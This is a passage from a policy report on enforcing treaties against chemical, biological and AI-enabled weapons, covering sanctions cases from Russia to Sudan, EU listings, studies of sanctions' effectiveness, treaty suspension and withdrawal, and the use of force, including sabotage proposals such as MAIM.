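The sanctions did not stop Russia from using chemical weapons, though they might have prevented some attacks. Penalties this mild were unlikely to outweigh whatever Russian leaders hoped to gain by killing an opponent. Russia has also faced far broader sanctions since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, which leaves governments less to add when it breaks another rule. The same problem arose with North Korea. After its agents used a nerve agent to kill Kim Jong Nam, its leader's half-brother, in 2017, the first round of sanctions largely repeated existing restrictions. The law firm Covington (2018) noted that the second round was overdue there too.

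### Sudan and the evidence nobody shared

In January 2025 *The New York Times* reported that American officials had concluded that Sudan's army had used chemical weapons at least twice in 2024, during its war with the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces. The State Department made its determination on 24 April 2025, and the first round of sanctions took effect on 27 June. Its *Determinations Regarding Use of Chemical Weapons by Sudan* (2025) waived the entire cut in aid, which was reasonable for a country at war, and allowed some arms exports to buyers other than the government.

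The second round of American sanctions on Sudan over chemical weapons came into force on 20 July 2026, almost a year late. *Additional Sanctions on Sudan* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, lists American opposition to international loans to Sudan, a wide export ban and a ban on flights by Sudan's state airlines. The United States waived the export ban for goods outside its control list. Baker McKenzie interprets the rule on loans as blocking help with basic human needs, but Sudan Tribune's *Sudan rejects U.S. chemical weapons sanctions as illegal* (2026) reports exemptions for essentials including food. The newspaper is probably right, because the statute behind the rule normally exempts such help.

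Sudan denies the charge. A national committee it set up reported in July 2026 that it had found no evidence at the sites it examined. *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the US ambassador to the OPCW said this was no substitute for independent verification and asked Sudan to admit the organisation's inspectors. Sudan answered that it had invited American experts and received no reply. It also accused Washington of bypassing the convention's procedures, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Rejects US Sanctions, Denies Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026).

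Sudan's complaint about procedure has some merit, whatever its army did. In November 2026, nineteen months after the American determination, the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said that nobody had given her staff detailed information about the allegations. The National's *Sudan shunned by anti-chemical weapons body amid scrutiny of army attacks* (2026) reports that she asked members to share evidence, confidentially if necessary. By then American newspapers had described photographs, videos and messages about the production of the weapons. The United States had a particular reason to let others check its case because of its 1998 strike on the Sudanese pharmaceutical plant.

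### The European Union's list of names

In October 2018, the EU adopted *Council Regulation (EU) 2018/1542* (Council of the EU, 2018), which penalises named people and organisations rather than a whole country. The EU freezes their assets in Europe, forbids anyone there to give them money, and bans the people from travelling to its member states. It can list those responsible for developing or using chemical weapons and those who provide financial, technical or material support, according to *EU sanctions against chemical weapons renewed for one year* (EU Reporter, 2021). Unlike the American law, this allows the EU to act against a weapons scientist before anyone uses the weapon.

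The EU's chemical weapons sanctions list grew from 15 people and 2 organisations in October 2021 to 31 people and 6 organisations five years later, according to The Brussels Times' *EU extends sanctions targeting chemical weapons as critical framework set to 2031* (2026). In July 2026 the EU added six Russians over epibatidine, a poison first found in the skin of a South American frog. The Council of the EU cited laboratory findings that the poison had very probably killed Navalny in prison in 2024. One of the six heads a laboratory at a military research centre, according to the Sanctions Monitoring Board's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1541* (2026), a Maltese government notice. Because epibatidine comes from an animal, it is probably also a toxin under the BWC, so these listings are about as close as the EU regime has come to biological weapons.

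An EU sanctions listing makes foreign laboratories, suppliers and banks wary of a Russian military chemist, even if he has no money in Europe and no plans to visit. It also harms ordinary Russians far less than a trade embargo would. People on the list can challenge the evidence in the EU's courts, a protection that a country under an American determination does not have in the same form.

The EU's voting rule is a weakness because all 27 member governments must agree to list someone, and the listing lapses unless they agree again every year. This is the reverse of snapback, since one government sympathetic to a listed person can end the sanctions by refusing to renew them.

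### How often sanctions work

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, is the best-known count of how often sanctions succeed. It scores each case from 1 to 4 for how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed, and counts the case as a success if the product of the two scores is 9 or more. The 1990 edition found 40 successes in 115 cases, or 35%. The 2007 edition, with Barbara Oegg as an additional author, found 34% in a larger set. Sanctions succeeded about half the time when the demand was modest, and less than a third of the time when it was a major change of policy or government.

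In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the American political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the 40 cases counted as successes and accepted only five. He argued that force had settled 18 of the others, that the target had not made the concession in 8, that 6 were ordinary trade disputes, and that 3 were impossible to judge. His count lowered the success rate across all the sanctions cases studied to about 4%.

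Elliott replied that Pape counted a case as a success only if sanctions worked without force, while her team had asked whether they made a useful contribution alongside other tools. Her question is more relevant to a response scale, since sanctions are only one of several measures. But Pape's count is a good reason not to expect sanctions alone to end a weapons programme that a government badly wants.

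Both counts largely leave out cases where a threat was enough. Daniel Drezner, in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), found that targets of American economic pressure often gave way before any sanctions began, and made larger concessions than those that held out. This creates a selection effect, because the governments that are easiest to persuade give in early and those that undergo sanctions are the most stubborn or the least dependent on trade.

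For example, suppose 100 governments consider a secret weapons programme and the threat of sanctions deters 60 of them. The other 40 go ahead, and sanctions stop 4. The success rate of imposed sanctions is 10%, although the policy prevented or stopped 64 programmes. If those 60 governments would have stayed out anyway, the policy stopped only 4 programmes, but the success rate would still be 10%, so it cannot be used to measure deterrence.

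The political scientist Nicholas Miller examined whether the threat of American sanctions deters states from starting nuclear weapons programmes in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). Congress made that threat much more credible with new laws in the late 1970s. Using data on countries from 1950 to 2000, Miller found that states that depended heavily on the United States became less likely to start programmes after this change. Sanctions against programmes already under way mostly failed, because by then only isolated governments were starting them.

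Miller's finding is the strongest evidence that sanctions deter weapons programmes, though in the same period more states joined the NPT and suppliers tightened controls on nuclear exports. It may also apply poorly to biology, where programmes are easier to hide and even a government very vulnerable to sanctions may go ahead if it thinks nobody will find out. It probably applies better to mandatory DNA screening, because many of the countries with DNA suppliers trade heavily with the United States and Europe, and regulators can check for screening openly.

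### When the law requires sanctions

Miller's result also suggests that laws requiring sanctions are useful, since a target government may not believe a threat that a president can quietly drop. But such a requirement can also leave the sanctioning government with too little discretion, as the 1994 law on nuclear tests did. The 1991 Act combines mandatory sanctions with waivers to avoid this.

A law that makes sanctions more likely but allows waivers may deter less than it appears to. Suppose a president free to choose would impose a penalty of 50 on a detected violation with a probability of 0.4. If the chance of detection is one half, the expected penalty is 10. If a law raises the probability of some penalty to 0.9 but waivers reduce the penalty to 15, the expected penalty falls to 6.75.

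Officials who dislike a mandatory penalty can also delay the decision that triggers it. The second round of sanctions was late after Salisbury, after Navalny's poisoning and over Sudan, and Congress had no simple way to enforce the deadline. Still, the law kept the issue under discussion when an administration might have preferred to drop it, and the public deadline made each delay visible.

### Libya and the value of relief

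Sanctions can change a target's behaviour only if the target believes that complying will end them. Libya is the best test, because it gave up nuclear and chemical programmes while sanctions were being lifted in stages. The United States already had broader trade sanctions in place when the UN imposed its own, after Libyan agents bombed an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988, killing 270 people.

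| Date | What Libya did | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| April 1999 | Handed over two Lockerbie suspects for trial | The Security Council suspended its sanctions |
| August and September 2003 | Accepted responsibility for its officials' actions and agreed to pay up to $10 million per victim | The Council lifted its sanctions permanently |
| December 2003 to April 2004 | Renounced its weapons programmes, admitted inspectors and gave up its enrichment equipment and bomb designs | The United States allowed travel, then most trade and investment |
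| September 2004 | Continued to dismantle its programmes | The United States unfroze assets and allowed direct flights |
| May and June 2006 | Had kept up its cooperation for more than two years | The United States restored full diplomatic relations and took Libya off its list of terrorism sponsors |

Libya also protected itself by paying in stages, which limited how much either side had to trust the other at any one time. It agreed to pay the families $4 million per victim when the UN lifted its sanctions, another $4 million when the United States lifted its own, and the last $2 million when the United States removed Libya from its terrorism list.

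Officials who took part disagree about why Libya gave up its weapons programs. Members of the Bush administration credited the invasion of Iraq, and the timing fits, since Libya approached Britain in March 2003, just before the war started. Flynt Leverett, who had worked on the Middle East at the White House, argued that Libya was responding to an explicit offer to lift American sanctions. Another former official, Martin Indyk, said that Libyan negotiators had offered to give up chemical weapons in secret talks in 1999. Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock, in *Who "Won" Libya?* (2005), gave most of the credit to a combination of pressure and diplomacy. In their view, it helped that Washington had stopped trying to remove the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, and that Libya's economy needed foreign investment.

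That last account fits the dates best. If Indyk's story is accurate, Libya was ready to bargain four years before the Iraq war. Yet it kept buying centrifuge parts during those years, so sanctions and talks had not been enough either. In October 2003 American and European authorities intercepted a ship carrying some of those parts, which must have made the programme harder to deny.

The Libyan case is less encouraging as a precedent. Gaddafi kept some chemical shells hidden, so sanctions relief did not secure full disclosure. In 2011 Western governments intervened in Libya's civil war in response to his attacks on his own people, and rebels killed him. North Korea's government publicly called Libya's disarmament a trap that year. Although the intervention was not a response to any weapons violation, a ruler deciding whether to disarm may not care about the difference.

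Lifting sanctions may also bring in little business. When restrictions returned to Sudan in 2026, nearly a decade after the United States lifted its comprehensive sanctions, Fenwick's *Recent Sanctions and Export Controls Updates* (2026) reminded companies that earlier relief might not be permanent. Companies that heed this will hesitate to invest in any country that has just come off a sanctions list, which makes the promise of relief a weaker incentive for the next violator.

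### Two rounds for the four model obligations

Governments could copy the two-round structure in their own laws and apply it to AI and biology. They would have to change the trigger, because a law that applies only once a weapon is used would miss nearly every violation of the four model obligations. The treaty's correction plans should still handle late filings and weak regulators. Sanctions would be appropriate for support for a weapon and for deliberate evasion that continues after a state has lost membership benefits. The entries in the table are illustrative.

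| Model obligation | What the determination must establish | First round | Second round | What would end the sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI-aided weapons work | The state ordered or knowingly supported a weapon, with physical or insider evidence as well as computer records | Freeze the assets of the institute and its directors; stop exports of DNA, laboratory machines and AI services to it | Ban loans to the government and exports of advanced technology to its military and state laboratories | Inspectors account for designs and materials, interview staff and return regularly |
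| Mandatory synthesis screening | Officials exempted a supplier or hid its records | Stop trade with that supplier | Stop buying DNA from any supplier in the country that has not passed an outside audit | A law is in force and suppliers pass unannounced test orders |
| Tested safeguards on AI models | Officials approved results they knew to be false, or blocked testing | List the officials; bar government purchases of the model | Refuse cloud hosting to untested models from that country | An independent laboratory tests the exact version on offer, and the developer repairs any failure |
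| Declarations and incident reports | Officials knew of a facility or accident and concealed it | List the officials; stop grants for new equipment | Oppose international loans except for health, food and other basic needs | The state corrects its declaration and inspectors visit the site |

A determination should rest on an independent finding where one exists, and otherwise on evidence that other governments can examine. Sudan's case shows that a national determination does little to help the treaty body if nobody shares the evidence. A common finding would also make it easier for countries to act together, as the United States and the EU did over Navalny in March 2021. The Brussels Times' *Nine nations pledge alignment with EU's extended chemical weapons sanctions* (2026) reports that nine countries outside the EU, including Norway and Ukraine, promised in November to follow the EU's chemical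 weapons sanctions.

Three months is a reasonable time for the test if the dangerous activity stops on the first day. Inspectors should be able to check the assurances, because a promise from a government that denies everything is worth very little. Compensation makes sense after an attack or an accident, but a skipped safeguard test may have no victims, so the state should pay for the repeat tests instead.

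Waivers should be narrower than in the 1991 Act. They could expire after six months unless the government publicly renews them, and never cover the institute or supplier that broke the rule. Hospitals, vaccine makers and outbreak monitoring should have permanent exemptions, so that nobody has to apply for a waiver during an epidemic. The 1991 Act also exempts many contracts signed before the determination, unless the president finds that a particular contract would help a country use the weapons. A law for biology should instead suspend existing orders for DNA and laboratory equipment until someone has checked them.

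These measures would work better against some countries than others. In 2025 China answered American trade measures by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics and weapons factories need. That November the two governments suspended some of their restrictions for a year, including an American rule that had extended export controls to subsidiaries of companies already subject to them. The United States could retaliate at least as strongly against any country that sanctioned it. Broad second-round measures are therefore most credible against small and middle-sized economies. Against the two largest economies, other governments are more likely to agree to sanction a particular institute and its directors, because retaliation over one laboratory should do less damage.

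## Suspending the treaty, withdrawal and force

If sanctions on a laboratory and its directors fail, the other parties can suspend the treaty or another promise they made to the violator, and a few governments may consider force. The violator can also withdraw from the treaty before any of this happens.

### When a breach releases the other parties

A material breach is the most serious kind of treaty violation. Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines it as repudiating a treaty without a right to do so, or violating a provision that is essential to the treaty's object or purpose. Secretly making a biological weapon would qualify on almost any reading, but filing a declaration late would not.

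In a treaty between two states, a material breach lets the other side end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. In a treaty with more parties, all the others must agree before they can end it or suspend it as a group, so a single ally of the violator can block them. A state that the breach "specially" affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any party can suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes everyone's position. Disarmament treaties are the usual example, because a country that gave up its missiles on the understanding that its neighbours would do the same loses its reason to go without them if a neighbour breaks the agreement.

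The procedure is slow. A state must give three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency. If another party objects, the two must seek a peaceful settlement, and after twelve months without one, either can request a conciliation commission. The commission has a year from its formation to report, and its report is not binding. Waiting too long is also risky, because a state that knows of a breach and carries on as before can lose the right to invoke it.

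Suspending or ending the treaty is not a useful response to violations involving biological weapons. In Article I of the BWC the parties promise "never in any circumstances" to make or keep such weapons, which leaves little room for suspending the ban because another party broke it. Most lawyers also think that customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, forbids biological weapons, and Article 43 of the Vienna Convention preserves such duties when a treaty ends. Responding with biological weapons would also endanger countries that had kept the rules.

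The other model obligations have a milder form of the same problem. If one country stops checking DNA orders, its neighbours would save their suppliers a little money by stopping too, but they would make an epidemic more likely.

### Breaking a different promise

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that an injured state may take in response to another state's violation. It doesn't have to involve the same treaty, so a government could respond to a violation of biotechnology restrictions by suspending an air traffic agreement. The *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) set out the conditions for countermeasures. The articles are not a treaty, but courts rely on them heavily.

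The International Law Commission (2001), the UN body of legal experts that drafted the rules on countermeasures, considered letting states respond to a violation only by suspending the same obligation that the violator broke. It decided against this partly because the limit would benefit the worst violators, whose conduct decent governments could not copy, and this reasoning applies well to biological weapons.

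Before acting, the injured state must call on the violator to comply, give notice of what it plans to do and offer to negotiate. It can skip the notice for urgent steps, such as freezing bank accounts that the violator might quickly empty. The measure must aim to bring the violator back into compliance, not punish it. It must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. It may not involve force, violate basic human rights or harm diplomats, and it must end once the violator complies and makes up for the damage.

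Two rulings give some idea of what counts as proportionate. In the 1970s France refused to let the airline Pan Am switch to smaller aircraft in London on its way to Paris, and the United States responded by ordering the suspension of Air France's flights to Los Angeles. Although the American measure was probably the costlier one, arbitrators accepted it in 1978 because the dispute involved a principle that mattered to many other air agreements. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube. Hungary had broken an agreement by abandoning a joint dam project, but the diversion deprived it of its fair share of the river.

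Many measures need none of this justification. A government that never promised to sell a country AI chips may lawfully refuse to sell them, without giving notice or keeping the refusal proportionate. Lawyers call this kind of unfriendly but lawful act retorsion. If a new treaty promises its members equipment or access to testing facilities, however, a government that withheld them on its own would be breaking a promise. The treaty can settle in advance who may withhold what. World trade rules, for example, require members to get authorisation before they retaliate.

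A government that takes countermeasures "acts at its peril", in the International Law Commission's words, because it becomes a violator itself if it is wrong about the violation, even if the mistake was honest. Biological evidence is so ambiguous that this risk is a good reason to wait for an independent finding. The Commission left open whether states not injured by a breach can take countermeasures, because there was little state practice to go on. A secret weapons programme may injure every party, since each gave up the same weapons, but a failure to screen DNA orders might not injure anyone in the legal sense until something went wrong.

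A state can still respond in kind by withholding information. Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, in February 2023. That June the United States stopped sending Russia missile test data and notices of where its missiles were, and revoked Russian inspectors' visas, but kept to the treaty's limits on warheads. It called these steps proportionate and reversible countermeasures. The response was legally very cautious, but Russia did not return to the inspections, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

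### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983 American intelligence found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to build new early-warning radars only on the edge of their territory, facing outward. A radar located inland or facing inward might help guide a nationwide missile defence, which the treaty banned. The Krasnoyarsk radar was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast, across Siberia.

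According to *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), Soviet officials then claimed that the radar would track satellites, although it pointed towards the horizon and could not scan overhead. Mikhail Gorbachev's government later offered to stop building if the United States stopped work on radars in Greenland and Britain, then to remove the equipment if Washington promised to stay in the ABM Treaty, and finally to turn the site into an international space centre. The United States turned down each offer and insisted on demolition.

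In September 1989 Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions, and a month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly called the radar a "clear violation". Demolition took years, and in 1992 the United States agreed in principle to let Russia turn what was left into a furniture factory, but apparently nobody ever made furniture there.

The American government never declared a material breach. The Defense Department wanted to declare one in 1988 to prepare the way for ending the treaty, but the State Department objected. The government also didn't carry out its main diplomatic threat. In March 1987 President Reagan called compliance with past agreements an essential condition for new ones, but he signed a new agreement nine months later. Koch and colleagues think that constant pressure from the highest level helped most.

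Pressure probably mattered, but so did the change of leadership in Moscow. Former Soviet officials said that the military chose Krasnoyarsk because a lawful site further north was on permafrost and would have cost much more, and that they expected Washington to treat the radar as a technicality. If so, the Soviet Union gained little from the violation, and Gorbachev, who wanted better relations and lower military spending, had little reason to keep it. The radar was also unfinished and impossible to hide, so the United States could safely wait.

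### The missile that ended a treaty

Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided.

In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. Russia denied this and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with missile defence launchers in Romania that could also fire cruise missiles. Russia acknowledged the missile only after Washington published its designation, 9M729, in 2017, and later gave its range as 480 kilometres, just under the limit. By then, American officials were saying that Russia had deployed it. The United States penalised two Russian companies involved and began research on a missile of its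 own.

In December 2018 the United States declared a material breach, with NATO's support, and gave Russia 60 days to comply. In February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and Russia suspended its own obligations too. The treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned.

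This was Iklé's restorative response, but at first it did not even cancel the advantage Russia had gained by cheating, because Russia already had its missiles in the field. Withdrawal also ended Russia's violation, because the treaty no longer bound it. American officials had another reason to leave. China had never joined and had built many missiles of this kind, so the treaty had lost some of its value to Washington whatever Russia did.

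| | Krasnoyarsk radar | INF missile |
|---|---|---|
| What the violator built | Two huge buildings, the taller about 80 metres high | Mobile missiles that look much like permitted ones |
| State of the work when the accusation became public | Unfinished | Tested, and deployed within three years |
| Violator's leaders | Wanted better relations and lower military spending | Wanted the missile |
| American response | Kept the treaty and demanded demolition for six years | Demanded compliance for over four years, then left |
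| Result | The violator admitted the breach and dismantled the radar | The treaty ended and the missile stayed |

A secret biological programme would resemble the missile much more than the radar, since it would be small, movable and hard to tell from lawful work. Ending a treaty over it would also do more harm. Koch and colleagues, who are sceptical of arms control in general, think the BWC may be worth having because it sets a norm, even though nobody can verify compliance well. Other countries would lose that benefit if they abandoned the ban in response to one violation.

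### North Korea leaves the nuclear treaty

Arms control treaties usually let a party leave if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. The NPT and the BWC both require three months' notice, with an explanation to the Security Council. No state has left the BWC, and only North Korea has announced that it was leaving the NPT, which it did twice.

In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites that might have shown how much plutonium North Korea had really made. In March North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After talks with the United States, it suspended the notice in June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. Under a 1994 deal it froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The threat to leave therefore brought North Korea benefits, although the freeze also kept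 it from making more plutonium for eight years.

The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of running a secret uranium programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, because it had already served all but one day of its notice period ten years earlier. Many governments rejected this reasoning, and the parties have never settled whether North Korea is still a member. The IAEA's Board reported the case to the Security Council in February, but the Council imposed no sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon.

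North Korea now faces some of the broadest sanctions in the world, so leaving the NPT did not protect it from penalties in the end. But it gained more than three years without inspectors or action by the Security Council, and it used that time to build a bomb. China opposed sanctions during those years and would probably have opposed them under any exit clause.

### Making exit less useful

Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, withdrawing from a treaty releases a state from future obligations but does not affect legal consequences that already exist. The Security Council applied this principle to the NPT in Resolution 1887 of 2009, which affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before withdrawing. The resolution also encouraged suppliers to reserve the right to take back nuclear material and equipment.

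In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends a five-year agreement to cap the computing power used to train AI models. A party could leave only because of extraordinary events, and would have to give four months' notice. He would allow exit because a country outside the agreement might suddenly acquire enough chips to catch up. Builders have put up a large data centre in as little as four months, so with that much notice the members could stay ahead. He would leave out the exit clause if no outsider could realistically compete.

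Four months' notice is fairly short, and would fall in the bottom third of 86 international agreements that Finke cites for comparison. (He gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but it is three in the treaty's text.) He deliberately does not cover disputed withdrawals, where North Korea's case would be most relevant. A biological treaty needs notice for a different purpose. A laboratory with a trained model and a stock of DNA needs no new data centre and might need only weeks to do something dangerous, so the notice period should give inspectors time for a last full check. Twelve months, as in the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, would suit that better.

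The table combines rules from existing treaties with illustrative versions for AI and biology.

| Remedy | Existing example | Version for AI and biology | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long notice | Twelve months in the nuclear ban treaty | Inspections continue, and become more frequent, until the last day | The state can expel the inspectors |
| No exit during an open case | The nuclear ban treaty keeps a state bound while it is at war | Notice does not start to run until the independent panel closes the case | The state may leave anyway, as North Korea did |
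| Continuing liability | Article 70 and Resolution 1887 | The panel can still make findings about earlier violations | Other governments still have to act on them |
| Return of supplies | Some nuclear supply agreements | The state returns machines and chips and loses remote access to AI models | Nobody can take back knowledge or copied files |
| Agreed response to exit | In 2009 the Council promised to address any NPT withdrawal without delay | Members stop supplying sensitive equipment on the day notice arrives | Non-members may replace them |

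An arms control regime could do much of its enforcement through supply contracts. If a country leases a DNA synthesiser that needs the maker's chemicals and software licence, the maker can withdraw both without sending anyone to collect the machine.

Finke warns that a state with no acceptable way out may stay in the treaty and cheat, especially if the others cannot physically stop it. Open withdrawal at least gives the other members a warning. The regime should therefore not punish withdrawal itself as severely as a weapons programme. A state in good standing should be able to leave and lose only the benefits of membership, while one that leaves during an investigation should face the same measures as if it had stayed.

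### When force is lawful

The UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another, with two exceptions: the Security Council can authorise force, and a state can defend itself, alone or with allies, if an armed attack occurs. Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent, but few accept that it may strike to prevent a danger that might arise years later.

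A government that refused inspectors or hid a laboratory would break the treaty without committing an armed attack, though deliberately releasing a pathogen in another country would probably count as one. In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor near Baghdad, arguing that Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. Iraq then secretly began a much larger weapons programme, and historians still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or brought it closer.

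### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

The most thorough disarmament of an unwilling state began after Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the Security Council made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq declaring its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and letting inspectors destroy what they found. Nearly all trade sanctions were to stay in place until it complied.

Inspectors from a special UN commission, UNSCOM, supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, filled and empty, and about 690 tonnes of chemical agents. The IAEA dismantled the nuclear programme. Iraq hid its biological programme until 1995 and presented its main production site, Al Hakam, as an animal feed plant. Coalition aircraft did not bomb Al Hakam during six weeks of heavy bombing in the war, because their commanders did not know what it was. Inspectors later found it by comparing purchase records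 and demolished it in 1996.

Koch and colleagues conclude that Saddam Hussein compromised only when he faced a military threat, but they judge that carrying out the threat in 1998 did harm. In December that year, after Iraq had obstructed inspections, American and British forces bombed about a hundred targets over four days. The inspectors left just before the attack and did not return for four years. Koch and colleagues suggest that inspectors working after a war should have armed escorts instead, which might have got them into some sites in Iraq without ending the inspections.

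In November 2002 the Security Council found Iraq in material breach of its obligations and gave it a final opportunity to comply. New inspection teams visited several hundred sites and found no active weapons programmes, though they had Iraq destroy dozens of missiles that exceeded the permitted range. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003, before the inspectors had finished. They argued that the breach had revived the Council's 1990 permission to use force, but most international lawyers rejected that reading.

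American investigators then searched the country for over a year. They concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons stocks in 1991 and had given up its biological programme by about 1996. Koch and colleagues count the war as having resolved the violations, though with enormous losses. That assessment is rather generous, since inspections and sanctions had already removed nearly all the weapons and the invasion mainly proved that they were gone. More than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died violently in the war and the years of fighting that followed. The sanctions, though peaceful, had also caused great hardship in the 1990s.

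### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

On 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance, Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites, military targets and scientists. On 22 June American bombers dropped fourteen of the world's largest conventional bombs on the underground enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. The United States told the Security Council that it was acting in collective self-defence. Many lawyers rejected this claim because nobody had shown that an Iranian attack was imminent.

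American estimates of the damage varied widely. A preliminary report by the Pentagon's intelligence agency, which leaked within days, estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's programme by months. In early July the Pentagon put the delay at one to two years. The strikes almost certainly disabled most of Iran's known enrichment machines, but Iran still had people who knew how to build more.

It is clearer that the strikes weakened inspections. In early July Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors left the country, and it later allowed only limited access. The agency had regularly checked Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium before the war, but after the strikes it could no longer account for the 440 kilograms, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it a little further. The agency reported no sign that Iran was rebuilding the bombed sites, but fear of another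 attack may explain that as well as the damage does.

Both the 1998 strikes on Iraq and the 2025 strikes on Iran destroyed buildings and ended the inspections that could have shown what remained. Losing inspectors would be even more serious in biology, because a dangerous culture can be hidden in a freezer, while satellite images can reveal an enrichment plant.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed using threats of this kind to restrain AI development. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, compares the situation to nuclear deterrence, in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. They call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to gain dominance by building a superintelligent AI, its rivals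 would sabotage the project. They might start with spying and covert cyberattacks on the training run, then attack power supplies, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. The threat is meant to deter states from trying.

The proposal has one advantage over the measures in most treaties, which is that a state can carry out sabotage without a vote, so nobody can veto it. The chance of a response in the deterrence condition therefore no longer depends on agreement among governments.

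A rival can sabotage a project only if it notices it in time, and a government that expects sabotage will hide its computers, spread them out or put them underground. Sabotage also only delays a project. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and within three years Iran had many more than before.

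Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the nuclear comparison soon after the paper appeared. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas under MAIM it threatens to attack first, based on a guess about how far a rival has got. AI improves gradually, so there is no obvious moment to strike, and a government could wait too long or start a war over an ordinary product by acting early. Bombing a data centre would also violate the UN Charter unless it met the conditions for self-defence, so a treaty could hardly list it as a penalty.

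*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics in this literature object that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies develop it, and that experts disagree about its risks. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because the differences show which nuclear policies would not transfer. In the case of MAIM, for example, deterrence theory helps to state exactly what would have to be true for sabotage threats to work, and several of those conditions are doubtful.

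### Small laboratories and copied files

MAIM depends on its targets being a few large, expensive data centres. The biggest general AI models need such data centres, but biological models like Evo 2 do not. To stop terrorists from using AI to make a biological weapon, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose controls on chips, better security for model weights and safeguards in the models themselves, rather than sabotage.

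Attacking a model is nearly pointless when many copies of it exist. Suppose a saboteur has a 90% chance of destroying any one copy. The chance of destroying all of them is 35% if there are ten copies and about half of one percent if there are fifty. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody knows how many copies there are.

An attacker also needs to be more certain of guilt when copies exist. By the earlier formula, if bombing an innocent laboratory would do 190 units of harm and bombing a guilty one would do 10 units of good, the attacker should be more than 95% sure. If other copies of the model and samples of the culture survive elsewhere, the good might fall to 1 unit, and the attacker should then be more than 99% sure. The United States was far less certain than either figure requires when it bombed the Sudanese pharmaceutical plant in 1998.

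An attack can also release the agent it was meant to destroy. In March 1991 American soldiers blew up an Iraqi ammunition depot at Khamisiyah without knowing that some of the rockets contained the nerve agent sarin. The Pentagon later estimated that the resulting cloud might have exposed about 100,000 American troops to traces of nerve agent. Unlike a nerve agent, which disperses and breaks down, a contagious pathogen could keep spreading.

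Force could make sense against a known stockpile or production plant if a state was about to use the weapon and no inspector could get in. That is close to ordinary self-defence, a right that a treaty doesn't need to grant and can't take away. Against a few people with a downloaded model and a rented laboratory, governments have much better options than bombing, because they can act through the laboratory's landlord, the DNA supplier and the police.

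## Reaching companies, laboratories and individuals

Police can act against someone with a rented laboratory only if he has broken a national law. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio laboratory technician with white supremacist links, bought three vials of plague bacteria by mail from an American culture collection. The United States had belonged to the BWC for twenty years, but owning plague was not a federal crime unless prosecutors could show that the owner meant to use it as a weapon. They instead convicted Harris of fraud for lying about his laboratory in the order, and he got probation.

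A treaty obligation reaches a company or a private person in five steps. The treaty binds the state, the state passes a law, a regulator checks compliance, the regulator or a court penalises violators, and the state reports the results to the other parties. The law's failure to cover Harris was a gap at the second step, and the BWC does little to prevent such gaps.

### National laws under Article IV and Resolution 1540

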